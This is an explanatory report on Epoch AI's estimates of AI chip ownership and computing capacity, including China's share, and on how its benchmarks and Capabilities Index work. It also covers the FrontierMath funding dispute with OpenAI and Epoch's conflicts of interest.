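Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on Epoch's estimates by disclosing sales outside China through October 2025. The company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figures are close partly because Epoch adjusted its model. After fixing a software bug, it got a total above Nvidia's figure and raised its price assumptions, which lowered the total. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better guide to the size of the model's errors.

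Estimates for Google are less certain. In January 2026, Epoch changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when Google switched to newer chips. These changes raised the estimated number of chips by only 5%, but raised their estimated computing capacity by 36%.

Epoch estimates who owns the chips from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total.

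Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity AI developers use, regardless of who owns it. The estimates draw on developers' statements about their power capacity, financial filings, analysts' estimates and the data centers dataset. For December 2025, they are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is uncertain because DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

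Some of these datasets rely on each other, so agreement between them is not always independent confirmation. Epoch uses data center estimates to count Amazon's chips, and it uses chip ownership to guess what is inside data centers. Epoch says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the owners dataset. But an error in the estimates for Amazon's data centers could still affect both sides of the coverage calculation, because the estimate of the world total partly depends on those sites.

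### China's share of computing capacity

The datasets give three different figures for China, each of which measures something different.

| Dataset | China's share | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU clusters | 15% | March 2025 | Performance of known clusters in China |
| AI chip owners | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Chips that mainland Chinese companies bought through official channels, including Huawei's |
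| AI chip imports | About 10% | 2022 to 2026 | Chips that ended up in China, including those made there |

The clusters figure is the least reliable because it comes from a small and uneven sample. Federal Reserve staff treat the dataset's Chinese capacity as a lower bound, but China's share could be too high if the dataset misses a larger fraction of US capacity. The much lower figure in the owners dataset, which tries to count all leading AI chips, suggests that it does. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because Epoch found that the share owned by Chinese companies had declined.

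The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers combined two estimates, one based on indictments and reports of missing chips, and the other on the number of Chinese sellers and the volume each handled. The largest unknown is how much smuggling escapes detection. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's capacity. Including it would raise China's share to about 8%, or between about 6% and 13% across the full interval.

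The imports dataset counts chips by location, regardless of who owns them. The imports figure also covers most of 2026, so it should not be expected to match an ownership figure for the end of 2025. Customs records can reveal some of the trade that official sales figures miss. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

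None of these figures shows how much computing power Chinese companies can use, because those companies can also rent chips in other countries, which the owners dataset counts as the cloud provider's. The owners figure plus smuggled chips is the best starting point for questions about chips that Chinese companies control, while the imports figure is better for questions about chips physically in China.

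### How fast is capacity growing?

Epoch has published several growth rates that are easy to confuse:

| What is growing | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World computing capacity, estimated from quarterly chip sales | 7 months | Since 2022 |
| Computing capacity added each quarter | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Largest data center, by computing capacity | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| Largest data center, by IT power | 10 months | Since mid-2024 |

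The first two rates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI describes the seven-month figure as the growth of total capacity, but calculated it by fitting a trend to the capacity sold each quarter since 2022. That period includes 2023, when quarterly sales of capacity grew at an annual rate of about 6x as companies rushed to buy H100s. Since 2024, according to Epoch AI, they have grown about 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months.

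Total capacity can also grow faster than additions for a while after such a surge. Suppose companies install 1 unit of capacity in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. Additions grow 2.5 times in each of the last two years. The total rises from 7 units in the second year to 22 in the third and 59.5 in the fourth, so it grows 3.1 times and then 2.7 times. In the third year, the total doubles about every seven months, while additions double about every nine. If additions keep growing at the same rate, growth in the total gradually slows to match.

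Over three years, doubling every seven months means growth of about 36 times, compared with about 16 times for doubling every nine months. The nine-month rate is the better starting point for projections because it leaves out the surge of 2023. Epoch sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appear in the company's accounts.

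## How does Epoch collect benchmark results, and how independent is it of the companies it tests?

Epoch tracks what AI models can do by collecting their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Some of the companies whose models it tests are also its clients, and OpenAI owns much of Epoch's best-known benchmark.

### Epoch's own tests and outside scores

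Epoch opened its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024 with results from tests its staff had run. In February 2025 it rebuilt the hub so that users could inspect individual answers (Epoch AI, *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub*, 2025). Each run now has a log with the prompt, the model's response and the score for every question. Users must pass a CAPTCHA to open a log, which keeps out bots that gather text for training AI models. Epoch also shares its code, though in 2025 it warned that the shared copies might differ slightly from the code it had run. The tests use Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK government, so other researchers can set up the same tests.

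The hub also includes scores from independent leaderboards and, mainly for older benchmarks, from developers' own reports. Only Epoch's own runs have a log, which is the clearest way to tell them from the other scores. The source matters because a developer can leave out tests on which its model did badly. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and relies on its own runs and the leaderboards to reduce it, because both include poor results as well as good ones.

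Two honest tests of the same model can give different scores because the result depends on the prompt, the available tools, the number of attempts and how long the model may reason. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 43 points on its combined index at the lowest effort setting and 57 at the highest. That 14-point gap is more than twice Astra's lead over its predecessor when the firm compared both at maximum effort at launch.

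Epoch sets detailed rules for FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, and publishes the full prompt in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model may write and run Python code, but each run must finish within 30 seconds. It can use up to a million tokens but must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. A company that allows more computing power or takes the most common of many answers may report a higher score. When OpenAI announced its o3 and o3-mini models, it gave two FrontierMath scores for each, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. A member of Epoch's team, commenting on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, said they didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores.

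### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score close to 100%, and few models have taken exactly the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around both problems by combining 41 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the approach, which comes from a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

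expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by ARC-AGI's slope gives 0.97, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI.

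| Model's ability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |
| 174 | 91% | Over 99% |

The last two rows apply the same formula to the ECI scores of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The results for the two models are nearly the same on ARC-AGI but differ by about four percentage points on WeirdML.

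Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. The calculation doesn't use training compute.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organization METR.

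In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, the latest record Epoch has announced. The previous high was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart and colleagues. By November 17, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was also in the top two. Epoch calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for models without this feature was 6 points a year.

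On November 4, 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method. It produces a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope, from which Epoch can calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change had little effect on scores, which moved by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. A model now needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to receive a score.

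These probabilities hold only if the formula is right and the benchmarks are a fair sample of what matters. The 99% figure therefore applies to the ranking on Epoch's benchmarks, and other benchmarks could produce a different ranking. In September, for example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index (2026), which uses a different set of tests.

A single number also hides differences in a model's abilities across fields, and Ho and colleagues call the assumption behind it over-simplified. A specialized model can have a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field. Epoch's separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity help show these differences. For example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its overall score suggests.

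Developers can also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so these models may trail closed ones by more than the index shows. High scores also don't guarantee good work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its staff tried six models on tasks from their jobs in November 2026. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI.

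### Errors in the tests

Some benchmarks contain wrong answers or badly worded questions. FrontierMath has had many, although mathematicians reviewed every problem. Its hundreds of original problems, most of them unpublished, typically take a specialist hours or days. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released that June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the total.

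A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. This lowers the scores of strong models the most, because weak ones would probably have failed the problem anyway. These errors therefore make the best models look closer to the rest than they are.

Epoch has also begun to check other people's benchmarks. Its Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart announced in October 2026, label a benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge. Users can filter the hub's list by these labels.

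### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, and that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only before OpenAI announced o3 on December 20. OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3, while no earlier model had scored above 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support", without mentioning that the company owned the problems or could see them.

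The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post. According to the post, Epoch had told the mathematicians to keep their problems secret and not even email them, but many didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work. Critics also argued that, even without training on the problems, OpenAI could test many versions of a model on them and keep the changes that raised the score, which no competitor could do. A comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* added that the problems could help OpenAI check a separate model used to guide training.

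Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, replied that the secrecy had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor answered that even a written promise would be hard to check. Epoch later weakened its defense by clarifying that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, though it had told only some of them.

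Besiroglu also mentioned a set of held-out problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch then explained that the set would have 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticized these shifting accounts and objected that OpenAI would still own the questions and see them in advance. This is a weakness because withholding the solutions prevents a model from memorizing them, but a company with the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them.

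The critics did not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but outsiders had no way to rule it out. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the company's sole access had "diminished confidence" in OpenAI's models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access and tell all contributors who was paying. The promises didn't change the existing contract, and in 2026 OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

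OpenAI still uses the benchmark to promote its models. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% for the model on Tier 4, the 43 hardest problems. Epoch's newer benchmark of unsolved problems is less vulnerable to this kind of dispute because nobody had the solutions when Epoch chose the problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures and required models to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

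### Who funds Epoch now

One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for about 96%, by value, of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Its grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* add up to $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Losing this funder would probably hurt Epoch more than losing any single client, though Epoch doesn't publish what its clients pay.

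Those clients and partners include four leading AI developers. Epoch's work with OpenAI includes the original FrontierMath contract and, in 2026, an audit of the benchmark's data. Epoch has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and tested its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. DeepMind also funded the research behind the ECI, and two of its researchers helped write the paper, but Epoch has full rights over the index. Epoch evaluated models for xAI in 2025 and ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Other partners include the EU AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater.

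Epoch says it does not lobby or recommend policies, and it promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. When choosing projects, it considers whether it can publish the results and whether it will have full editorial control over them. Epoch added the question about editorial control after Sevilla's June 2025 statement. It prioritizes publication but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects.

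Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which it says would give it more money if AI becomes more important. This gives it a financial interest in the industry whose growth it measures, although it describes the investments as part of a diversified portfolio.

### Where a conflict could matter

A conflict of interest could affect several datasets, but outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

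| Data | Possible conflict | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath scores | OpenAI can see many of the problems | Twelve public problems and the test settings |
| Epoch's runs of other benchmarks | Epoch works for some of the developers | Logs and code; many tests are repeatable |
| ECI | DeepMind funded the research behind it | Public code and scores |
| Training compute | Epoch estimates figures for its clients' models | The calculation, if the developer published the inputs |
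| Data centers | Epoch owns AI stocks | Permits and satellite images |
| Chip sales | Epoch owns semiconductor stocks | Company accounts, but not all the assumed prices |
| Chip users | Epoch estimates its clients' computing capacity | Public statements, but not companies' internal records |

FrontierMath raises the most serious concern, because the conflict of interest is documented and most of the problems are private. The ECI is easier to test, because anyone who distrusts the FrontierMath results can remove them, rerun Epoch's code and see whether the ranking changes.
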